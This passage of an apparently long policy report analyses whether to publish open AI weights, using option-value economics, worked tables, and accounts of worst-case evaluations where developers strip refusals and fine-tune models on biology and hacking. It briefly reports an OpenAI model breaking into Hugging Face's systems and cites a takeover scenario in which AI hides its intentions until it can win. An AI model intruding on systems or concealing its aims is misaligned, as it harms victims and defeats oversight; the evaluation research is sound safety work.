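A closed model can also escape control while its developer still holds the weights. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, even though OpenAI had the weights and the logs. But Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible, as Artzi points out, and OpenAI could stop the model, just as Anthropic switched off two models after the June export order that Khawam describes. When somebody runs published weights on their own machines, the victim may never learn which model attacked, let alone find a company that can switch it off.

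### Waiting for a first, limited harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that open-weight AI can last, but in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) he argues against spending political effort on restricting it in advance. He says people hate preparing for disasters but love reacting to them afterwards, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after Covid. Campaigners should therefore demand action in advance only where waiting for the first warning shock would be too late. Alexander thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of criminal misuse of open weights.

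His argument treats each release as one step in a series. If models become more dangerous gradually, the first serious harm will come from a model that is only slightly too dangerous, and governments will then stop the releases that would have been much worse. With hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits against careless companies, and then a panicked ban. Biological attacks frighten him more, but he notes that the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia killed a median of zero people. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and the government would respond by banning everything.

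Alexander also gives the best counterexample to his own argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe.

The chance of this depends on how often people attempt such attacks and how long the window lasts. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine doublings, so the window would last about nine months if effectiveness doubled every month, and about three years if it doubled every four months. If attempts come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in a window of *T* years is e^(−*rT*). The rates and windows below are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

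| AI-assisted attempts a year | No warning in 9 months | No warning in 18 months | No warning in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| One | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| Two | 22% | 5% | Under 1% |

If progress is slow, Alexander is probably right that a warning will come. If progress is fast and attempts are rare, the chance of a warning is close to even. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. Going from one attempt a year to two would cut the chance of no warning in nine months from 47% to 22%. That is a real improvement, but 22% is still a large risk to accept when the alternative to a warning is a pandemic.

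The table also makes his argument look stronger than it is, because it counts any attempt before the end of the window as a useful warning, and governments need time to act. If a ban takes six months, only an attempt in the first three months of a nine-month window comes soon enough, and at one attempt a year there is a 78% chance that none does. Someone also has to notice that the attacker used AI. The attack itself may not reveal this, since an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one because of AI looks much like any other. OpenAI can search its logs after an attack, but a model on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with its developer.

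A ban also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. It stops later releases, but the strongest model already public stays public, and people keep fine-tuning it. Alexander's plan works only if society can live with that model indefinitely. He may be right that it can when the risk is hacking. His case is weaker for biology, where skilled users could turn an early model that seems only moderately dangerous into a more dangerous one.

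Alexander's second answer to the counterexample is that hacking alone will get people's attention before biology becomes critical. The autumn of 2026 was an early test of this. In October a run of serious vulnerabilities came to light in widely used software, an episode people in the industry called Black October. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list what followed, including a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and at Fireworks. The damage was about what Alexander predicted, but on 30 November Nanos and colleagues thought the public seemed neither to care nor to understand.

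This is weak evidence against him. A few weeks is a short time for a political reaction, some items on the list were botched upgrades with no attacker, and Nanos and colleagues don't say that the Binance thieves used an open-weight model. But that last omission is a problem for a plan that relies on the public blaming open weights for the first harm.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the US and China had both signalled limits on open-weight models. The US was preparing to put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, and China was weighing export restrictions. This counts against Alexander's claim that governments won't act early. But Uren writes that the US aimed to protect investment in its own leading AI models, and a measure designed for that purpose would do little to keep criminals from using weights that are already public.

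### Withholding can be hard to reverse too

Defenders of open weights also argue that restricting release could have permanent effects, which the case for caution leaves out. Lambert warns that a country that bans open models would "immediately and likely irrevocably" lose its influence over the technology, because another country would build the best ones and become the centre of the field. Saxe thinks it is very risky for American developers to abandon the market for leading open-weight models. Events in June give this worry some support. The day after the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off its two models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders, as Lawfare reported. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Z.ai must have been preparing its release for some time, so the shutdown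 is very unlikely to have caused it, but the shutdown was excellent publicity for it. Once a government or company has built its systems on Qwen, it has reasons to keep using it.

Others fear a permanent concentration of power. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this the clearest argument for open models. Alexander describes the choice as one between being free yeomen and corporate serfs. If AI becomes essential to most work, a few companies that control access could decide who uses it and for what. Artzi adds that a variety of models may protect against everyone thinking alike.

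The fear is reasonable, and Amodei, the leading sceptic of open weights, shares a version of it. He worries most that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress its own people, and he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and never released. He therefore agrees that keeping a model closed can also have irreversible consequences.

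Lambert warns about a general national ban, which Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated. That warning doesn't show that a developer does irreversible damage by holding back one model, since the developer still has the weights and can publish them later. Early users may settle on a competitor's model in the meantime, but the developer can try to win them back.

The two fears also conflict. A country loses influence by withholding models only if someone else publishes good ones, and then the closed developers don't have a monopoly. If nobody else publishes, power may well become concentrated, but no foreign open model is drawing users away. Both could happen in part, for example if the public models are good enough to attract users but too weak to challenge the leaders. Anyone who makes both arguments should explain which situation they expect.

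Open weights are also an imperfect remedy for concentrated power. Alexander points out that people who hold a model's weights can use it but can't become frontier developers themselves. Somebody still has to pay for the next model, and Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy is behind much of the current supply. If so, users would depend partly on Beijing for new models. But if Beijing restricts exports, it can't take back what its companies have already published, and that permanence is the main attraction of a release for people who fear losing access.

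Commercial interests influence much of this debate. Artzi notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia gains when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Academics such as Artzi need open models for their research. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

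### What the objections deny

None of these objections shows that copies disappear. People who point to theft and distillation come closest to disputing irreversibility, but their point is that closed models can also leave permanent copies. That narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't make a published model easier to recall.

Running costs and obsolescence can both limit the harm from surviving copies, but at different times. A very large model is expensive to run when it first appears and gets cheaper every year, while defences against it, at least in software, improve. The worst period may therefore come some time after release, when criminals can afford to run the model and many of its targets still lack adequate defences. Adequate defences against biological weapons may take years to arrive, or never arrive.

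Alexander's argument and the warnings about lost influence and concentrated power are reasons to judge a series of releases, or a national policy, rather than a single release, so a government should take them seriously. They are less useful to a developer deciding whether to release one set of weights whose safety it doubts. That developer can still publish after waiting three months, but a later ban won't bring back copies of weights it has already released.

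## Weighing release now against waiting

Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether to take an irreversible step now or wait, mostly in decisions about forests and factories. Their methods can be used to calculate whether waiting is worth the delay in benefits, and often it is not.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner can preserve the land now and build on it later, but can't get the old forest back after building.

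Planners usually compared the average benefit of building with the average cost, and built if the benefit was larger. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because the averages leave out what they might learn later. If new evidence shows that the forest is valuable, planners can act on it only if the forest is still standing.

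Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applied the idea to companies. Suppose a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building today is worth $300 on average, so the textbook rule would be to build now. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the company avoids owning a factory that makes $50 widgets. The freedom to wait is worth the difference, $86. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Pindyck writes that a company "kills" its option to invest when it invests, and should count the lost option as part of the cost.

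Waiting can also be a mistake. If Pindyck's factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because a year of lost sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. A company may also have no time to wait, for example if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule of committing only when the loss from deferring exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

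The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision only if there is also a chance to learn more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail even with a chance to learn more if people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

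### A worked example

Suppose a model will be useful for two six-month periods, and publishing its weights brings a benefit of 10 in each. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing also causes harm of 60 in each period. The expected harm is 6 a period, so publishing is worth 4 a period on average. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether the model is dangerous, whatever the developer does. The numbers are invented, and benefit and harm can be measured in any shared unit, such as lives or money.

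| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, irreversibly | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, then publish if the model is safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Release now, withdraw if the model is dangerous | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting has an expected value of 9, from a 90% chance of a safe model worth 10. Publishing now has an expected value of 13 if the developer can withdraw the model later and 8 if it can't. The difference of 5 comes from the 10% chance of being stuck in the second period with a model that does 50 more harm than good. A developer that can't withdraw the model and asks only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms would publish now, even though waiting has a higher expected value.

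The 13 is roughly what a developer could get by keeping the weights and offering the model as a service. That estimate is too high, because a service doesn't help a hospital that can't send its records to another company. But a service that delivers half the benefit may still be better than nothing while the developer waits, which is one reason to open access in stages.

"Option value" can refer to different quantities. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes the version that grew out of Arrow and Fisher's paper from the one that Pindyck and Avinash Dixit popularized in a 1994 book. Arrow and Fisher's version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example this is 5, because a developer that waits gets 9 if it learns the truth, but 4 if it learns nothing, since it will then publish anyway in the second period. Dixit and Pindyck's version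 measures how much better off a developer is if it can wait and learn than if it must publish now or never. This is 1, the difference between 9 and the 8 it gets from publishing now.

Waiting is worth 9 here, compared with 8 for publishing now. The 9 is the option value of 5 plus the 4 that comes from being able to publish later even without learning anything. Traeger shows that leaving out the second part is a mistake, which in this case would wrongly favor publishing now.

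### Delay without learning

The example assumed that the truth always comes out during the wait. Suppose instead that it comes out with probability *q*. If it doesn't, the developer knows no more than before and has one period left, in which publishing is worth 4 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 9*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 5*q*. This exceeds 8 only if *q* is above 0.8.

A developer that withholds the weights for six months and studies nothing has a *q* close to zero, so its expected value is 4 instead of 8. The delay halves the expected harm, but it also halves the larger expected benefit, and the developer then publishes the same model with the same 10% chance of disaster.

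David Krueger's objection that tests can show danger but not safety doesn't change this formula. A test might catch a dangerous model with probability *q* and never raise a false alarm. If the developer withholds any model that fails and publishes any that passes, accepting that a few of those will be dangerous, waiting for the result is again worth 4 + 5*q*. The test then has to catch more than 80% of dangerous models to justify the wait. If it also wrongly fails 5% of safe models, it has to catch more than 89% of dangerous ones. If it wrongly fails more than about 11% of safe models, it isn't worth waiting for even if it catches every dangerous one.

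These thresholds are high, but they fall quickly if the model will be in use for longer. With a wait of one period, *q* has to exceed only 0.4 if there are three periods instead of two, and only 0.2 if there are five. The developer still gives up one period of benefit, but what it learns protects people in all the remaining periods. How long a developer should be willing to wait therefore depends partly on how long published weights would go on doing harm. If dangerous biological abilities last for a decade, as Mcmurchie expects, a modest chance of discovering them can justify a delay of several months. The same delay requires a much better chance of learning something if better defences will make a hacking model harmless within a year.

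The developer must also be willing to act on bad news. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions isn't automatically an option. It is one only if the person deciding has a real right to stop, a limit on what they can lose, and a real choice to make later. If a company has promised investors a release date and will keep to it whatever the tests find, it gets 4 from waiting, however good the tests are.

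Waiting can also lose users permanently. If some settle on a competitor's model in the first period, publishing in the second brings less benefit. In the example, losing a ninth of users cancels the advantage of waiting. Lambert's warning about lost influence is right on this point.

### Whether learning requires release

Formal models of AI adoption differ on the right speed largely because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they can be that none is coming. In this model, the best plan is to start with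 the sectors where the harm would be smallest, expand slowly, and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

They find, surprisingly, that after some point, the faster a new technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so rapid improvement raises the stakes. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. Someone who doubts that damage grows with capability has no reason to accept this result, but the assumption fits AI models reasonably well, since a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to both defenders and thieves.

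Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes, mostly for simplicity, that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning. He contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He asks whether the prospect of learning should make society adopt AI faster or more slowly than it would if it expected to learn nothing.

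| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

In the worked example, the case for releasing early is strong when the developer can reverse its decision. If release is the only way to learn whether the model is dangerous, and the developer can withdraw it afterwards, a trial is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is as high as 28%. Without any learning, release would stop being worthwhile at about 17%. At 28%, the trial has an expected loss in the first period, but the knowledge gained makes up for it in the second.

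If release is irreversible and is still the only way to learn, we learn nothing by waiting, so *q* is zero. Publishing the weights at once is then worth 8, and waiting is worth 4. Gans also allows partial adoption. With the example's numbers and no discounting of the future, the best choice in his model is to adopt 90% immediately, which is worth 8.05, barely more than the 8 from full adoption. So irreversibility alone gives an optimist little reason to hold back when there is nothing to learn by waiting.

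Gans is right that some harms appear only when people use a model, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. But OpenAI learned of it while the weights were on its own servers. A developer can usually learn by doing if it offers the model as a service it can withdraw. Gans's case for speed is strongest when adoption is reversible.

Publishing weights is also a poor way for a developer to learn about its model, because the developer can't see what people do with them. Outside researchers do learn from published weights, but they could make many of the same discoveries if the developer gave them early access.

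*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, since a side effect may become visible only after people have lived with the technology for long enough. The company cares less than society does about the harms, or gains more from success. A regulator has to choose a policy without knowing exactly what the company knows or wants.

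They prove that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how fast the company can scale, which the regulator raises as good news comes in. The company may scale more slowly than the cap allows. When it does, it usually has private reasons for caution, and society benefits from that caution too. Among policies with this worst-case guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator will always have reason to stick to later. But publishing weights ends the developer's control over the model in a single step, so a cap on speed can govern the steps before publication much better than publication itself.

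Koh and Sanguanmoo add that time can reduce the danger, because people can use it to develop vaccines, laws or safety techniques. In the worked example, this would lower the harm of 60 even if nobody learned anything about the model. A delay that gives companies time to fix flaws in their software is therefore useful, but the developer should be able to say who is fixing them.

They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. Hindsight is a weak test of such a decision, though. In the worked example, waiting is the right choice even though the model turns out to be safe, and the wait unnecessary, nine times out of ten. The letter was also about training models, and a company that trains a model can still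 keep it closed.

All these models treat society as a single group that gains or loses from delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates skilled attackers, casual criminals and defenders, who may find substitutes for a withheld model at different speeds. In its illustrative figures, skilled attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders take about 17 months. After a year, a skilled attacker has a 61% chance of having found one, and a defender has a 50% chance. Under these assumptions, waiting holds back defenders more than skilled attackers, who worry governments most. It still holds back casual criminals, who have few other ways to get a comparable model. If defenders find substitutes faster than skilled attackers do, waiting holds back the skilled attackers more.

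It then compares four policies, ranging from keeping the model closed to publishing it with minimal restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best under some combinations. Keeping the model closed was best in 18% of them, but this share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. The analysis also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute and how much harm casual criminals would do with a published model.

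Companies may not make the calculation on society's behalf. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms tend to adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, a developer that keeps all the benefit but bears less than 92% of the harm will prefer to publish at once. However, a company that gives its weights away also gives away much of the benefit, and keeping a model closed protects its subscription income. Acting in its own interest can therefore lead it to withhold too much as well as to publish too soon.

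### The dispute over precaution

In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that people who want to restrict open models should first have to produce confident evidence. He wrote in August 2025, just after OpenAI published gpt-oss and, two days later, launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Meta, long a champion of open weights, had suggested it might keep its most capable future models closed. Brooks thought companies were settling into a habit of opening only models behind the frontier and using uncertainty about the risks to justify it.

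He says that risk depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. The estimates behind calls for restriction seem to him too speculative. He cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of advanced AI, and that AI's real-world effect on the making of pandemic pathogens is still unclear. Others besides developers can also prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix software, and suppliers can refuse to sell the ingredients of a weapon.

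Brooks thinks precaution has downsides too. If the best models are always closed, everyone who needs one has to rent it from a few large companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". Developers were by then making heavy use of the freedom to adapt open models, and had shared more than 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. He adds that licensing and liability rules burden open developers most, who have no control over what others do with their models.

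Brooks concedes that published weights may be impossible to withdraw if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. He would accept a rule requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document the reasons for their decision. But he wants developers to publish unless there is good evidence against doing so.

The main reply is that good evidence may come too late. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* discusses this problem from the 2026 safety report, led by Bengio and colleagues and written by more than 100 experts. Policymakers can act before the evidence is complete, or wait for evidence that often arrives only after a technology is in wide use. If a rule requires proof of harm from real use before restricting the release of a model's weights, the restriction will always come too late for that model.

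Brooks compares AI with groceries, electricity and the web, which nobody would restrict without compelling evidence of harm. But a shop can recall bad food and a utility can cut off a faulty supply, while a developer can't recall published weights. Medicines are a closer comparison, because a patient can't undo the harm from a bad one, and Gans notes that they are commonly screened before sale. Brooks himself likens the tests he would accept to those in health care and nuclear power, where regulators can refuse permission as well as ask for documents.

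The evidence has also changed since Brooks wrote. He said in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's $1,000 attack on Firefox followed just over a year later. This supports the reply, because models' abilities grew too fast for people who demand settled evidence to keep up easily. But it doesn't show that Brooks was wrong about the 2025 models, and a developer that withheld one of them because of what models might do in late 2026 would have gained little.

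The argument that evidence comes too late also has a weakness. Anyone can imagine an undiscovered danger in any model, and no amount of testing will rule it out. Applied without limit, the argument would justify withholding every model forever, which has a value of 0 in the worked example.

### Where the two sides disagree

The worked example can show what the dispute is about. Each row below changes one input, holds the others fixed, and gives the point at which the answer changes.

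| Input | In the example | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 10% | Above 9.1% |
| Harm per period if it is | 60 | Above 55 |
| Benefit per period | 10 | Below 10.9 |
| Chance of learning the truth while waiting | 100% | Above 80% |
| Users lost for good by waiting | None | Below 11% |
| Share of later use that a withdrawal would stop | None | Below 20% |

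Brooks would estimate a lower chance of danger than his opponents do, and less harm, since he expects banks, suppliers and security companies to prevent some of it. He would estimate a larger benefit, because he counts independence from large companies as part of it. The example is so finely balanced that a small change in any of these estimates would make him right. The two sides disagree least about irreversibility, the last row, because Brooks accepts that withdrawal may be impossible.

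Brooks's opponents sometimes overlook how likely a delay is to produce new evidence. They reply that evidence may arrive too late, but this is a good reason to wait only if evidence will arrive during the wait. If a danger will appear only after millions of people have the weights, waiting six months won't reveal it. The developer then has to decide on the evidence it has, and Brooks can fairly ask what the delay would achieve.

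Brooks's demand for confidence is harder to place in the table. Suppose experts can't agree whether the chance of danger is zero or 20%, and both seem equally likely. The average is still 10%, so publishing now is still worth 8. Low confidence in an estimate doesn't make the danger smaller, because the true figure could be higher as easily as lower, but it isn't enough to justify waiting either. If research would settle which figure is right, without showing whether this particular model is dangerous, the developer would publish and gain 10 if the chance is zero, and would withhold the model if it is 20%. Waiting is therefore worth only 5.

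The burden of proof matters most when testing ends and nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Brooks's rule is to publish in that case, and a strictly cautious rule is to withhold. If the chance of danger is 10%, publishing in the second period is worth 4 and withholding is worth 0, so Brooks's rule is better. At 20%, publishing loses 2 on average, so the cautious rule is better. The better choice changes at a one in six chance of danger, which is the ratio of the benefit to the harm. If the model could do harm of 600 instead of 60, it changes at one in sixty. After inconclusive tests, a developer can therefore reasonably publish a model whose worst likely use is writing spam but withhold one that might help someone make a virus.

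## Testing what others could make of the weights

A developer gains from delaying a release for tests only if the tests would reveal a danger, and tests of the model as shipped often wouldn't. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. One test asked about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to its release. The model scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy that no longer refused and was better at biology, and this copy scored higher than human experts, whose approximate score the paper gives as 20%.

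If the model were closed, its score of zero would have been a fair guide to what most customers could get from it, but the modified copy's score matters more when deciding whether to publish the weights. A worst-case evaluation tests both the model as shipped and what a capable adversary could turn it into.

By the summer of 2025, few developers had reported testing what others could make of their weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three leading open-weight developers had disclosed. Meta said it had checked its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a brief check of how often Qwen-2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests of R1 at all. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that any of the three had tested a model with its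 safeguards removed.

### How a worst-case evaluation works

The evaluator first chooses which harms to test for. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far below a worrying level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that. An evaluator can miss a harm by leaving it off the list, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. For each harm on the list, Tse and colleagues advise looking hardest at "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether an attack can succeed. In biology, one candidate is the ability to work out why an experiment failed, since someone with a recipe may still be unable to make it work.

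The evaluator then has to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds in a framework produced jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Ordinary users depend on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can retrain parts of a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain all of it. Well-resourced groups have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

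The stronger groups matter even though they are rare, because a professional team needs to strip a model's safeguards only once. If it publishes the result, ordinary users can download a version that they could not have made themselves. An evaluator who assumes a weak attacker because most users are weak will therefore underestimate what those users can get.

The evaluator then attacks the model by removing the safeguards from a private copy, training it to be as good as possible at the harmful task, and giving it whatever tools a real attacker would use. Simulated attacks like this raise the lower limit on the model's worst behaviour, often by a great deal, but they don't set an upper limit, because a richer or cleverer attacker might succeed where the evaluator failed. Tse and colleagues say that asking a model questions gives only a lower limit and that simulated attacks give a tighter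 upper limit, but the second claim is too generous. The evaluator still has to judge how much further someone else could go.

Evaluators also have to compare a model's score with other scores. Those of human experts suggest whether the model could stand in for an adviser the attacker lacks, while those of models people can already get are the basis for estimating marginal risk. Evaluators then have to put limits on the uncertainty, which comes partly from noisy scores but mostly from everything they didn't try.

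### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good software for training models, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. They then acted as the attacker, using the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

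The researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss not to refuse requests. It then complied with nearly every unsafe one and kept its general ability. They trained a second copy on biology, including how to look things up with a web browser, and a third on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The researchers mainly compared results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the level it calls "High". In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model. They also tested three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

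In biology the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained copy beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers pick up on the job, but did worse on the other three. It still couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one of these tests, OpenAI had biologists write down 52 procedures they had used and that nobody could find online, and 12 biologists with PhDs set the human score. Here gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models, with or without the extra training. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the trained copy was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

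In cybersecurity, by contrast, the extra training barely helped. On challenges meant for professionals, the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The trained copy mostly failed at the ordinary parts of working alone, for example by wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would attract attention.

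OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training had not brought gpt-oss to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several things their tests may have missed. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting an attack among several agents. They didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which might have taught the model more than their method did. They trained only gpt-oss for harm, so they probably underestimated what rival models could do and overstated its lead over them.

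OpenAI's serious but failed attempt is good evidence, since few attackers in 2025 had better tools. The comparison used to judge the result is weaker. It measures gpt-oss against o3, and o3 against the High threshold, so it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. By then the company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far above the models in the comparison. OpenAI was also judging its own release, though SecureBio's tests give some outside support.

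### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety organisation, wrote free software that lets others run a simpler version of this test. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

Directly measuring how well a model answers real weapons questions would require a set of those questions with expert answers, and publishing that set would itself be dangerous. An indirect score multiplies two easier measures, the share of dangerous requests the model complies with and its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science. A model that answers 85% of the science questions correctly scores 0.81 if it complies with 95% of the dangerous requests, and 0.04 if it complies with only 5%.

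Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. With safeguards on, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With the safeguards removed, the models complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy hardly changed. Meta's safety training had trained the models to refuse dangerous requests but had not reduced their knowledge of biology.

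The gap widened as the models got bigger. Larger models contain more knowledge but also refuse more reliably, so most models with safeguards scored below 0.05 at every size. Without safeguards, scores rose steadily with size. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would have concluded that a model with 405 billion weights was about as dangerous as one with 1 billion. Qwen-2.5 models followed the same pattern.

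The measure is crude and may exaggerate the danger, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still give poor instructions. The tests also covered only two model families, both older and with fairly light safeguards. Some ways of removing safeguards made a model's ordinary answers 10 to 30 points worse, which might have deterred attackers, but another way did no noticeable damage.

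The software mainly measures the knowledge a model already contains. It does not train the model on anything new, and further training can add a great deal.

### What a test of GLM-5.2 could have foreseen

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its hacking ability about level with that of a Claude model from February and well below that of the strongest closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

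On 14 August, about five weeks after the date on that assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the result of much more training on the same base model, as Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported. Z.ai's own model card shows how much that training added:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in code) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
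| ExploitGym, attacks built within 2 hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, attacks built within 6 hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (general work at a command line) | 4.6% | 28.3% |

GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws rose a little, and its ability to turn them into attacks more than doubled. On ExploitBench, it came close to the score CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although CAISI and Z.ai ran the test somewhat differently. The model hadn't grown. Lambert pointed out that it had about 750 billion weights, a third as many as its rival Kimi K3, so anyone who judged danger by size would have wrongly picked Kimi K3 as the more dangerous of the two.

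CAISI left the safeguards inside GLM-5.2's weights switched on, so it warned that its results on misuse were a lower limit. Removing the safeguards would probably have made little difference to the ExploitBench score, because CAISI found no refusals in the ten tasks it checked. An evaluator could have discovered the missing ability only by training the model further.

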